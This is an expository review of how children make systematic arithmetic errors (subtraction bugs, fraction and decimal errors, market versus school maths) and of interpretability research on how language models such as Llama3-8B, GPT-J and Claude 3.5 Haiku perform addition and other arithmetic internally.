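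Explaining a bug has to start with what the child was taught. Children with a bug called Always-Borrow-Left borrow from the leftmost column, no matter which column needs it. VanLehn traces this to textbooks that introduce borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units. A child who concludes that the rule is to borrow from the leftmost column gets all of these problems right. On 365 − 109, the same child takes one from the 3 rather than the 6 and answers 166 instead of 256.

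But the lessons alone do not determine the bug. "Always borrow from the tens column" also fits every two-column subtraction problem, but VanLehn knew of no child who had followed that rule. Even Always-Borrow-Left appeared in only six of 375 students with bugs. A forecaster who knows the textbook can list the mistaken rules that fit it, but also has to know which ones children find natural.

### How long a bug lasts

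Brown and VanLehn explain many bugs as improvised repairs. A child who has not learned to borrow from zero reaches an impasse, a step the child believes is impossible, and does something to get past it. Three children who are missing this same piece of knowledge might make different errors on 305 − 117. One might skip taking ten from the next column but still turn the 5 into 15, and get 198. Another might go back to the units column, take the smaller digit from the larger, and get 192. A third might borrow from the hundreds instead and get 98, the answer that Borrow-Across-Zero produces.

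If children improvise their repairs, one child might use different repairs on different problems. Repair theory predicted this switching, called bug migration, before researchers saw it in the data. VanLehn describes a third grader who got four subtractions right and then missed two that required borrowing from zero. The child skipped that step on the first, then took the smaller digit from the larger on the next problem.

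VanLehn's Southbay study shows how many children's errors fit a stable set of bugs. Of 1,013 students, 98 made no errors and Debuggy attributed the errors of another 198 to slips. It found a set of bugs for 340 and could not analyse the remaining 377. It therefore diagnosed 47% of the students whose errors went beyond simple slips. This is close to the figure in Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, who report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors fail on about half of the children they analyse. (This is John Burton, not the author of Debuggy.)

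According to VanLehn, the main problem was that many students made too many slips for a program to find the underlying pattern. Others seemed to give up partway through the test and switch to something easier, and several seemed to have copied from a neighbour. The usual test had only twenty problems, too few to check whether a child made the same error on nearly identical ones.

In a smaller study, VanLehn gave third graders two tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Each problem on the first test had a close match on the second. The results for 67 children show how well performance on the first test could predict performance on the second.

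| What happened over the two days | Children | What the first test could predict |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, or slips alone | 35 | Mostly right answers, with slips in unpredictable places |
| The same bugs on both days | 3 | Which problems would go wrong, and the wrong answers |
| The same impasses, but different repairs | 12 | Which kinds of problem would cause trouble |
| Impasses that appeared or disappeared | 13 | Little about where trouble would arise |
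| Errors that analysts could not explain | 4 | Nothing specific |

Repair theory accounts for the twelve children who changed their repairs, but not for the thirteen whose impasses appeared and disappeared. An impasse should come from a gap in what the child knows, and that gap should remain the next day. People did this analysis by hand because Debuggy could not detect bug migration. VanLehn admits to hoping for bugs that would confirm the theory, a bias absent from the program's diagnoses.

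The share of children with bugs also depends on when they take the test. Among third graders tested late in the year, analysts found bugs without migration in about a quarter. Early in the year, more than half had bugs, because many children had not yet been taught the whole procedure and had to improvise.

### Errors that follow the textbook

Bug analysis starts from one child's answers, but one can also start from the problems children practise. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler's *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic* describes FARRA (Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations), a computer model that assumes children form strong links between the correct procedure and the types of problem they meet often, and weak links for rare types. When the link is weak, a child may use a procedure from another operation.

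Multiplying fractions provides a clear test. To multiply two fractions, you multiply the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, or denominators, whether or not the denominators match. For example, 3/5 × 1/4 = 3/20 and 3/5 × 1/5 = 3/25. But in the textbooks analysed for FARRA, multiplications with unequal denominators made up 29% of all fraction problems, and those with equal denominators made up only 1%. In a 2013 study by Siegler and Pyke, sixth and eighth graders correctly answered 58% of multiplications with unequal denominators and 37% of those with equal denominators.

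The typical error carries over a procedure from addition. To add 3/5 and 1/5, a child adds the numerators and keeps the denominator, which gives 4/5. Multiplying the numerators and keeping the denominator gives 3/5 × 1/5 = 3/5, which is wrong. An evaluator who had seen a child correctly multiply 3/5 by 1/4 could reasonably expect the child to solve 3/5 × 1/5, but for many children would be wrong. We can't tell from the 21-point gap how much of the difficulty comes from the problem being rare and how much from its resemblance to an addition problem.

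FARRA also predicted specific wrong answers. On 14 of the 16 problems in Siegler and Pyke's study, the model's most common wrong answer matched the children's. The model's error frequencies correlated with the children's at 0.878.

The model's developers also varied its settings for learning and decision-making, which produced several kinds of simulated child. Some usually chose the right procedure, some used one procedure, either addition or multiplication, for nearly every problem, and some mixed their procedures. Together, these patterns covered 90% of the children in Siegler and Pyke's data. This is weaker evidence than the match on specific errors, because many different sets of answers would fit the mixed pattern.

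Braithwaite and colleagues then tested the theory on decimals, which it was not built to explain. In textbooks, 95% of decimal addition and subtraction problems use two decimals, while 61% of multiplication and division problems combine a decimal with a whole number. Earlier studies had found that children did better on the more common combination, but in some of the comparisons the rarer problems also needed more calculation. The new study removed this difference and tested 92 sixth and eighth graders. The children were again more accurate on the combinations that are more common in textbooks, and most errors came from procedures that would have been right for another operation or type of number. For example, a child who answers 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8 puts the decimal point where it would go in an addition.

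Some children make these errors despite knowing enough to spot them. In an earlier study, sixth and eighth graders correctly judged on 95% of trials that adding a decimal to a whole number gives a larger number. Yet 5.1 + 0.46 = 0.97 is a common error, even though the answer is less than 5.1. Braithwaite and colleagues suggest that children usually draw on this understanding only when they doubt their procedure, much as children in the strategy choice model count only when they doubt their recall. In the decimal study, children who showed doubt more often also showed such understanding more often while calculating. A test of what a child understands may therefore poorly predict whether the child will catch a mistake.

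### Market sums and school sums

FARRA deals with differences between written problems. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied the larger difference between a market stall and a school test. They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also attended school, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

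In Kolkata, researchers posed as customers and bought unusual quantities of two goods from each of 201 child vendors. A customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out a total of 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and change of 163 rupees. In each of three transactions, at least 95% of the children were right by their second try, and most worked in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard school test. Only 54% could do two-digit subtraction, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

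In the Delhi study, working children did better at market transactions and schoolchildren did better at written division. Of 400 working children, at least 96% succeeded in each market transaction, but only 15% could do the division. Of 200 schoolchildren of similar age, 56% could do the division. When these schoolchildren played shopkeeper in a pretend market, between 51% and 69% got each transaction right, even though they had pen and paper and no time limit.

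Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. The unusual quantities made it unlikely that the working children had memorized their prices. Encouragement and an easier start reduced the children's reported stress but did not improve their results on abstract subtraction, and rewards made no detectable difference to either group. They also wrote a word problem that should have felt familiar to everyone, in which a boy takes 200 rupees to market, buys two vegetables and has to work out how much money he has left. Without pen and paper, 36% of the working children solved it at the first attempt, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

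Many working children broke a hard problem into easier ones, for example by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 + 43. Schoolchildren relied on writing instead, and some wrote out 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s. These methods are slow, and children who depend on them struggle without paper, so the 1% figure partly reflects the ban on paper. In the earlier Delhi study, schoolchildren had paper and unlimited time, and they got 96% of hypothetical market transactions right after a chance to correct themselves.

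The working children also changed their methods as problems moved further from their daily work. Only 4% used pen and paper for a single item that they sold, compared with 29% for two items in familiar units, 41% for two items in unfamiliar units and 58% for problems with no concrete setting. Accuracy fell from 96% for an item at its usual price to 61% for two items in unfamiliar units. Some of that fall comes from the extra steps. But Banerjee and colleagues attribute the poor results on abstract problems mainly to children abandoning methods they used well and trying school procedures they had barely mastered. A forecaster who correctly identified a child's strategy at the stall would still mispredict the child's performance on the school test, because the child would use a different strategy there.

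The study can't isolate the effect of market work, because it did not assign children to work or to school, and the schoolchildren in Delhi had completed about one more grade on average than the working children. It does show that neither kind of success reliably predicted the other.

### Forecasts for groups and for single children

Forecasts for groups were accurate when researchers knew what the children had been taught. Counts of textbook problems predicted which types of fraction and decimal problem would be hardest, and FARRA predicted the most common wrong answers. VanLehn also succeeded with Sierra, a simulation that learned subtraction from textbook lessons and then repaired its own impasses. Three analysts had searched the Southbay tests thoroughly and had a list of 103 bugs that they thought was nearly complete. Sierra generated bugs they had not considered, and six of these turned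 up in the children's work, though it did not predict which children would make those errors.

The two-day test gives the best measure for individual children. Twenty-eight children had bugs or impasses, not counting those who made only slips or whom the analysts could not diagnose. The exact wrong answers were predictable for three, and the kind of problem that would cause trouble was predictable for fifteen, including those three. More general diagnoses also lasted better in algebra. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* found that many bugs were unstable and that stable ones were uncommon. Rule-space analysis, which describes the skills a student has or lacks instead of the exact faulty procedure, gave more stable results.

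A theory that allows for changes of strategy fits more children, but its forecasts are less specific. Southbay's diagnostic test had seven columns that required borrowing from zero. For one incomplete procedure, Sierra found 20 ways of completing the test if the child always made the same repairs. If the child could choose again at each of these columns, VanLehn estimated about 20⁷ possibilities, or 1.3 billion, although many would give identical answers.

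A group's accuracy also doesn't show which children are predictable. When 37% of the answers to equal-denominator multiplications are right, some children may nearly always be right, others may always use the addition procedure, and the rest may switch between the two. A few well-chosen problems could be enough to identify the first two kinds of child and predict their next answers. For a child who switches, even a correct diagnosis gives only the probability of an error.

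## Identifying how a language model does arithmetic

Psychologists find out how a child did a sum by watching, asking and timing, but these methods don't work well on a language model. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, so its speed reveals little about its method, and its own explanations can be wrong. When Anthropic researchers asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. It then said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools, but its internal activity showed a different method.

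Researchers therefore change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues did this for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, then repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. (The numbers in these names are billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. GPT-J has 6 billion.)

### Finding the circuit for 226 − 68

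Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number below 1,000. The problem "226 − 68 =" therefore takes four tokens, and the model has to produce the whole answer, 158, in one step.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the components responsible by activation patching, which means replacing a component's activity on one problem with its activity on another. They first ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded what every component did. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but gave one component its recorded activity from 21 + 17. If that component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They measured the effect as

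E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) ÷ P\*(158) ],

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first term is 2, the second is 0.5, and E is 1.25. A component with no role scores 0.

The important components form a short chain. Neurons in the first layer add facts about each number, for instance that it is above 100 or ends in 8. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one each from the first number, the operator and the second number. The neurons in the last sixteen layers work out the answer there. Addition, subtraction and division each needed only six attention heads, while multiplication needed twenty.

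To check that this circuit was enough, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activity over many problems. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. This measure compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit of any token, on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0. The right answer can be close to the top without being first, so 96% is not the share of problems the circuit got right. The researchers used only problems that the model had already answered correctly, so the figure does not cover the model's mistakes.

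### From neurons to heuristics

The same method works on single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough to do the arithmetic, or 3,200 for each operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation were unique to it.

One subtraction neuron, number 12,439 in layer 24, responds to problems with answers between 150 and 180 and makes the model more likely to give those answers. Other neurons respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, and they often pass information to later neurons instead of directly making an answer more likely. Nikankin and colleagues looked through the activity patterns and defined five types of heuristic.

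| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a given remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has given digits in given places | The answer has 5 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | 68 − 68, where the neuron favours 0 |
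| Several answers (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

The problem 226 − 68 fits the first three examples, and the matching neurons' small contributions add up to make 158 the most likely answer.

A program then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. If 1,000 problems met a heuristic's condition, for example, the program took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many met the condition. For neurons that favour answers directly, it instead took the problems on which the neuron contributed most to the right answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one heuristic.

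This figure is weak evidence by itself. The program could match a neuron to any of many intervals, remainders and digit patterns, and one neuron could match several. One addition neuron, for example, counted as a detector of answers from 240 to 270, answers from 250 to 300, and answers with 5 in the tens place. The 60% threshold also lets a neuron match a heuristic even if it responds weakly to many of the problems the heuristic should cover.

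### Disabling the heuristics

Ablation provides stronger evidence. In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that matched a particular heuristic, then tested the model on 100 problems that met the heuristic's condition and 100 that didn't. For instance, disabling the neurons for even first numbers should reduce accuracy more on problems like 226 − 68 than on problems like 227 − 68. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on the matching problems, and by less on the others.

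The model still got about two-thirds of the matching problems right, partly because some neurons never responded to all the problems they should have covered, and partly because a problem that loses one heuristic still has several others supporting the right answer.

In the other experiment, the researchers started with a single problem, listed the heuristics that should apply to it, and disabled the neurons that best matched them. This did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply, in both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. So the numbers in a problem are enough to identify many of the neurons that the model needs to solve it.

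### Why sums fail

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B goes wrong on problems that fall in the gaps between its heuristics. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the ones it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average. If gaps were the cause, those problems should have had fewer.

The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons contributed to the logit of the correct answer. This total was only slightly higher for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong.

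An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose ten neurons match one problem and each adds 0.30 to the logit of the right answer, totalling 3.0. Fourteen neurons match another problem, but each adds only 0.20, totalling 2.8. If the strongest wrong answer has a logit of 2.9 in both cases, the model gets the first problem right and the second wrong, even though more heuristics match the second. A neuron can contribute too little because it responds weakly or not at all, as when an "even first number" neuron does not activate for 226, or because it barely favours the right token.

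An evaluator who mapped when each heuristic applies and flagged the problems that matched the fewest heuristics would therefore flag the wrong ones. To predict failures, the evaluator would need to know how strongly each heuristic contributes and how much total support each wrong answer receives. This experiment did not measure that total. The average difference between right and wrong answers is slight, so many individual problems would probably be hard to predict.

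The experiment is also small, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Llama3-8B's accuracy ranged from 84% on multiplication to 97% on addition. If the sample of wrong answers contained more of the harder operations, the operations themselves could explain some of the difference in matching neurons.

### The same mechanism throughout training

A model might begin with one method and switch to another during training, as children often do. Nikankin and colleagues checked for this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. They compared the final version, at step 143,000, with earlier copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, starting from step 23,000.

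The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. At each stage, the neurons that kept their roles until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. The others gradually lost their importance. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

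The comparison starts at the earliest copy that could do arithmetic reasonably well, so it can't rule out a different method before then. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic, and a model that had mastered addition might have changed its method during training. Even the final version got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, largely because half of them had the answer 0.

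### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers used a different technique on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable pattern. They then traced which features led to the answer 95. Because the imitation is imperfect, they checked the result by suppressing features in the original model.

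They found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

No step in this account carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. A sufficiently accurate estimate makes that step unnecessary. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so the answer would be ten too low.

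Suppressing features had roughly the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91. These results do not fit well with the obvious explanation that the remaining digit replaces the suppressed one. Adding 9 + 9 does give a last digit of 8, but 6 + 6 would give 2, not 1.

The "6 + 9" feature is there for a mathematical reason. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). It follows that

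f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a feature responds to every sum equal to 5. Both terms on the left are then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. A feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs such as "6 + 9" provide.

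The same feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry was likely to be minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

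The two paths differ in how far they could generalize. A table of all pairs of last digits gives the correct last digit for whole numbers of any length, so this path alone would be an algorithm for last digits. The estimate isn't guaranteed to work for longer numbers, because it must still be within 5 of the answer, which is a much smaller fraction of the total when adding two six-digit numbers.

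### Numbers on a helix

A rival account holds that language models add by a single geometric method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that a model's internal list for a number *a* is close to a fixed combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

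The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a clock hand that makes one full turn every T units. A line combined with a circle is a helix, and this helix has four circles.

On such clocks, adding numbers means adding angles. The hand with T = 10 turns 36° per unit, so it stands at 216° for 36 (the same position as 6) and at 324° for 59 (the same position as 9). Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The hand with T = 100 turns 3.6° per unit, and 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95. A network that has only the cosines and sines could add the angles using the identity

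cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with its nine-quantity approximation. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work at all.

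Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the part of the network that performs the central step, combining the angles, so its use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, than in GPT-J, which got 80.5%. They suggest that Llama3.1-8B may use additional methods.

The Clock is also less general than column addition. Its hands return to the same positions every 100 units, so only the steadily growing quantity differs between 42 and 142. The researchers kept to two-digit sums partly because they found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently.

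A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), supports part of the account in Llama3.1-8B, the model where the account was weakest. The study examined how the model calculates with hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, for instance, the model would first compute 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 to 3, for March. The addition step uses periodic quantities like those in the helix, and the study traced this step to 28 neurons.

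### Separate circuits for each digit

In another account, different neurons handle different decimal places. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 probably helps compute the units digit, because all three sums have 7 + 1 in the units column.

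They tested the resulting groups of neurons by swapping activity between problems. In one example, while the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, with only the last digit taken from the other problem. In Llama3-8B, swaps in addition problems produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

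On average, 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B belonged to at least one of the circuits, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. A neuron can be sensitive to a digit but have little effect on the answer, so selecting for sensitivity will collect many more neurons than selecting for effect.

The main experiments also excluded every sum with a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model's answer usually shifted toward 572 rather than 582, so the last digit changed but no carry reached the tens. They conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere. Since most three-digit sums have at least one carry, their account leaves out a step that most sums need.

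*Addition in Four Movements* looks for that information in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. It trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activity to test what information can be decoded from it. Probes could detect the form of the problem by about layer 14, and the carries and the total by about layer 19, but they decoded the separate digits of the answer reliably only in later layers. The right answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

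This order suggests that the model first computes the total and then breaks it into digits, which would conflict with separate circuits for each digit. But the probes for the total had to distinguish answers within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509. Those answers differ only in their last digit, so the probe may have read only that digit. Finding carries in the activity doesn't show that the model uses a carry step either. In 36 + 59, the units must have produced a carry because the last digit of the answer, 5, is smaller than the 6 in 36. Showing that the model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, such as a swap or an ablation.

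### Do the accounts conflict?

The same neurons could fit both the heuristic and the Clock descriptions, although the two seem opposed. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and the neuron responds only when this exceeds 0.9. It responds to 5, 15, 25 and so on, so an observer would record the heuristic "the sum ends in 5". Another neuron with the same threshold, a period of 100 and a peak at 92 responds to sums from 85 to 99, which the observer would record as a range heuristic. Both heuristics are accurate, but they omit that the neurons' inputs are parts of the same Clock representation of the sum, with different periods.

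The way contributions add up is also the same. Suppose that, for the sum 36 + 59, neurons of all four periods favour each candidate answer s according to how closely it lines up with 95. If the four periods count equally, the total support is

S(s) = cos(2π(s − 95)/2) + cos(2π(s − 95)/5) + cos(2π(s − 95)/10) + cos(2π(s − 95)/100).

The answer 95 gets 4.00. The nearest numbers, 94 and 96, get only 1.12, but 85 and 105 get 3.81. We could describe this as many small contributions that single out 95, or as one trigonometric calculation. Either way, the most likely mistake is an answer off by ten.

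GPT-J makes this mistake. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its wrong numerical answers to addition problems were ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. They attribute the larger share of low answers to a general bias in the model's logits towards smaller numbers.

Baeumel and colleagues also found that some of the most digit-sensitive neurons in Llama3-8B looked like the heuristics in the table above. A neuron for even answers was in the units circuit, and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, though they describe this analysis as small and preliminary.

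Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of a larger mechanism, and some neurons support this view. One neuron in their subtraction examples most favours 192, 384, 288 and other multiples of 8. Whether a number is a multiple of 8 depends on its last three digits, so this neuron does not belong to the circuit for any one digit. None of the Clock's four periods would single out multiples of 8 either. Anthropic's researchers also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, and periodic waves can't describe these features.

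Conclusions about how a model does arithmetic therefore depend partly on whether researchers study single neurons, where they find many narrow rules, or the model's whole list of internal values, where they find a few shared quantities. The two accounts disagree about the model itself only where they predict different behaviour.

### Observations that would tell them apart

One such difference concerns range neurons. If a neuron that seems to detect answers from 85 to 99 is really responding to a signal with a period of 100, it should respond again from 185 to 199. Nikankin and colleagues' published examples for addition in Llama3-8B are mixed. One neuron's top ten tokens all end in 63 or 64, including 163, 263, 363, 464 and 963, as a period of 100 would predict. Another neuron's top ten are the numbers from 250 to 259, without the 150 or 350 that such a period would also predict. A count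 across all 3,200 neurons would show which kind is more common.

A model that adds column by column and sometimes drops a carry should give answers that are ten too low only when the units add to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, sums that need this carry were no more common among the answers that were ten too low than elsewhere, which counts against dropped carries. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that Llama3-8B handles carries separately, and the same test could show whether this is a weak point in that model.

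Researchers could also rotate the model's internal representation of a sum directly. If one circle represents the last digit of every sum, a 36° rotation around it should raise the last digit of every answer by one. If the model relies on separate rules, the same rotation should change some answers and leave others alone. The helix worked on numbers left out of its fit, which is some evidence for a shared circle, but it represents the numbers being added rather than their sum.

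Researchers can also test whether a model uses the same components for different kinds of problem. The "6 + 9" feature works in citations and tables, and Llama3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months. This makes it less likely that those models learned a separate set of rules for each setting. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems written in symbols, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) investigates whether the heuristic neurons are the same when a problem is written as text or code.

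### Old and small models

All of this evidence comes from models that are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J appeared in 2021 and Pythia-6.9B in 2023. The Llama 3 models, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024. The models have between 6 and 9 billion parameters, except for Llama3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. The problems are small too. Most use numbers of two or three digits, and the model usually answers without writing out any working.

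The findings may not carry over to other models. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently, since column addition depends on having separate digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models of other sizes to have learned other algorithms. Even within one family, the digit swaps worked about half as often in Llama3-70B as in Llama3-8B. To learn how a current model adds, an evaluator would have to repeat these experiments on that model, which requires access to its internal activity.

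## Testing whether heuristics and algorithms fail differently

Examining a model's internals to find its strategy is slow, and it helps an evaluator only if models with different strategies fail on different problems. A direct test would need two models trained on the same data that score equally well on familiar problems, with good evidence that one uses an algorithm and the other a patchwork of heuristics. Researchers would give both the same unfamiliar problems and compare their errors. Each existing study meets some of these conditions.

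### What each strategy predicts

A model's errors may be scattered, fall in one class of inputs, or begin suddenly above some size. An algorithm can produce all three patterns, so the last two do not prove that the model relies on heuristics.

| Pattern | How a patchwork produces it | How an algorithm produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | The right answer wins by a small margin, and sometimes loses | Each step has a small chance of a slip |
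| Errors in one class | The rules for that class are missing or favour a wrong answer | A step is missing, as in the subtraction bug Borrow-Across-Zero |
| A sharp limit at some size | The rules cover only the sizes seen in training | The system runs out of room, as Bloch's binary search did |

The way errors change from one problem to another is more informative. Suppose a model adds column by column and slips on 1% of columns. It will get 97% of three-column sums right and 67% of forty-column sums, and we can calculate the second figure from the first. If its accuracy on forty-column sums is 5%, occasional slips can't explain the errors.

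An algorithm's output also depends only on what its steps use. Column addition works equally well on common and rare sums. A navigator who keeps track of position should give the same directions from a street corner whichever route led there. Errors that depend on such irrelevant details suggest heuristics, although one of the cases below shows that this clue can mislead too.

### Networks that learned an algorithm

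The best-known example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. It learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. It used a Fourier method much like the Clock, the angle-adding algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models.

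This network's vocabulary stops at 112, so it can't be tested on larger numbers. The result shows that a learned algorithm can fill the gaps within a fixed range, but not what happens beyond it.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any working. Carries are harder here than in addition because they can be as large as 30. If S is the sum of the digit products in a column and c is the incoming carry, then

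digit = (S + c) mod 10, and next carry = ⌊(S + c) ÷ 10⌋.

With S = 47 and c = 5, the total is 52, so the digit is 2 and the next carry is 5.

When the researchers put a space between digits, their best model got 89% of the products exactly right, compared with 1% without spaces. They suggest that each space gives the model a free position to prepare the next digit, and they found the incoming carry encoded at these positions as an angle on a ring.

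To check whether the model used the ring, they paired problems that had the same S in a column but different carries, then copied the activity at the space before that digit from one problem to the other. For example, S = 47 gives the digit 7 with a carry of 10 and the digit 2 with a carry of 5, so copying the activity from the second problem to the first should change the 7 to a 2. When they copied the activity just before the model's last layer, the digit in the fourth column from the right changed as predicted in 84% of cases. Some other columns responded only partially. Because the paired problems had the same S, the ring might encode the total S + c rather than the carry alone.

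The best model's remaining errors were mostly in the two middle digits, which depend on the most digit products, and were almost always off by one. We would expect this from a network that carries out a sound procedure imprecisely, since a carry that is too high by one makes the digit too high by one. An evaluator could forecast the size and position of these errors, but not which problems will cause them. But the study tested only four-digit multiplication, and the model without spaces was too inaccurate to serve as a comparison.

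### Forecasting from the task

Other researchers start with the task and ask whether transformers can easily represent a procedure for it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper's restricted version, RASP-L, lets programs compare two positions or move to the next one, but not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

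"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on familiar lengths.

Copying illustrates the conjecture. To copy "a c d b", a model that has just written "c" can find the earlier "c" and write the letter after it. This doesn't work for "a b a a b", because different letters follow "a" in different places, so the model must track its position. As the conjecture predicts, models generalized to longer strings without repeated symbols but failed on strings with many repeats. They also generalized on counting, sorting and finding the most frequent symbol. On ordinary addition, models did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than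 those in training.

Zhou and colleagues then made addition easier by labelling the digits, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7". Some models wrote the answer starting with the leading digit, and others starting with the units digit. Both generalized to sums of longer random numbers. On sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1,000, the models that started with the units digit still generalized, but those that started with the leading digit failed completely.

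A test on random sums misses this failure because a long carry chain needs many consecutive columns whose digits add to nine, and only about one column in ten has such digits. A model that writes the leading digit first may have to check every column for carries, while one that starts from the units can work out whether there was a carry from the digit it has just written. Models that started from the leading digit also generalized to long chains when the researchers included more of them in training.

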